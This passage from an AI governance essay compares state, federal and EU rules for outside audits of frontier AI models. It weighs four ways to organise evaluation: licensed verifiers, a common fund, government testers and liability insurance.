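Illinois has gone furthest in requiring audits. Its law covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all the material it reasonably needs, but may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on the premises. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

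*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act and has adequate internal controls. The auditor doesn't have to measure how dangerous the models are. Developers write their own safety frameworks, including the danger thresholds, so a company could pass its audit by carefully following a weak framework. Failing to have an audit can cost up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with just enough revenue to be covered by the act, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

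California's SB 813 creates official verifiers but doesn't require anyone to use them. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets verifiers charge the companies they assess "reasonable market rates". Earlier versions, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have made courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is only relevant evidence. This is an improvement, because the stronger legal protection would have given companies more reason to seek a lenient verifier.

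The companion law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars auditors from auditing systems they helped to build. A firm may not assign anyone who worked on the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months, and individual auditors may not seek or accept a job there during the audit. An earlier version also banned such jobs for 12 months afterwards, but legislators removed that rule. Auditors can therefore apply to the company as soon as the audit ends, so the law does little to reduce the bias that comes from hoping to be hired.

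OpenAI supported both Californian laws, while the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association, feared that they would add to a patchwork of rules, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). In its comments on SB 813, BSA also objected that the bill set few objective minimum qualifications for verifiers. The state agency could still add more of them when it writes the criteria.

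Connecticut's consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help companies in court but not fully protect them. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers, both in Connecticut and under the federal bill.

That bill, the FRONTIER Act, is a stand-alone measure taken from a broader draft called the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July with cosponsors from both parties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says it aims to replace a patchwork of state rules with national ones. The Department of Commerce would license the verifiers. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared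 Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the AI bills approved by committees over the summer had reached the House floor. If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before the current term ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

Illinois accepts compliance with a federal standard only if that standard requires audits at least as rigorous as the state's own, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Congress could still explicitly override the state law.

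The European code supports the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that may pose systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and couldn't appoint one. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is sensible when evaluators are scarce, but it gives a reluctant developer little reason to search hard.

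### Four ways to organise outside evaluation

Supporters of licensed verifiers point out that legislators understand AI less well than the companies do, and that detailed rules soon go out of date. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the required level of safety and licensed private regulators compete to find good ways of achieving it. A regulator that did poor work would lose its licence. This system could produce better tests than a government department would, and produce them faster.

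Verifiers that compete for developers' business may also compete to be lenient, as the rating agencies did. A regulator can correct this only if it can recognise a lenient verifier, and disasters are too rare to reveal one. If one model in a thousand would cause a catastrophe, a verifier that passed every model could have a perfect record for years. The regulator would have to repeat some of the evaluations itself, as the engineers did in Gujarat. The Great American AI Act draft would also have protected verifiers from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, so they would have lacked one of the main reasons accountants have to be careful.

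A common fund avoids the competition for clients. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At mid-2025 spending levels, that meant roughly $10 million to $50 million each, similar to what large listed companies pay for a financial audit. The fund would choose and pay the assessors and move them to another company after a set period. Kalkar and colleagues would make payment compulsory. Evaluators would submit bids with detailed plans, and a committee would judge them on quality before price. A developer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but couldn't pick a replacement.

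This design is the closest of the four to the one that worked in Gujarat. Its main difficulty is finding people to assign. METR's 11-week study of Anthropic's pace took about two and a half full-time staff, or 27.5 person-weeks. Similar studies twice a year at five developers would take 275 person-weeks, or between five and six people working all year. But METR's study covered only one question, and a fund would also need experts on weapons, hacking and deception, at enough separate organisations to make rotation possible. A fund could pay to train new evaluators, but this would take years, and until then it might keep assigning the same few people who are friendly with the industry.

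Government testers don't depend on developers for fees or future contracts. They can also see classified information about weapons, which private evaluators mostly can't, and a law can give them access that no company may withdraw. The UK AI Security Institute has shown that a public body can find serious misbehaviour in an advanced model. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The United States has a voluntary government review of new models, which President Trump set up by executive order in June 2026, according to Latham & Watkins.

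The companies could capture the agency. Many of the New York Fed's examiners deferred to the banks despite having legal powers and public salaries. Governments also have their own interests. A government that wants its country's companies to lead in AI may not welcome a finding that delays them. It may also be a customer. California's agencies, for example, now have access to Anthropic's Claude, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Public pay scales make it harder to compete for experts, and an agency that can't recruit enough of them may delegate the work back to the developers, as the US aviation regulator did with Boeing.

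LawAI proposes requiring AI developers to buy liability insurance, so that the organisation judging the risk would have a financial stake in judging it accurately. An insurer loses money on claims if it underestimates a danger, and loses the customer to a cheaper rival if it overestimates it. No other design penalises both mistakes so directly. Safety inspection has partly grown out of insurance before. Koivula and Tlaie describe how, after a fatal boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which was the beginning of the TÜV organisations.

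Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn which ones were dangerous. Insurers could learn about common AI harms, such as leaked data or bad medical advice, in the same way. But they have no record of AI catastrophes to learn from, and a widely used model could cause losses for thousands of customers at once. An insurer also can't lose more than it has. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The average annual cost to society is $100 million, but the average loss to an insurer with $20 billion is only $2 million. The insurer would have one-fiftieth of the incentive to prevent the disaster, even if it had estimated the probability correctly.

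Insurers don't always try to make their customers safer. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 that insurers often find it easier to raise the price, limit the cover or exclude the risk. American nuclear power offers a partial solution. Each plant's owner buys private insurance up to a limit, all the owners must contribute if an accident costs more, and the law caps their liability above that. Sharing the cost gives every owner a reason to care about safety at the others' plants. The owners also inspect each other through an industry institute, whose ratings can affect their insurance premiums but are not public.
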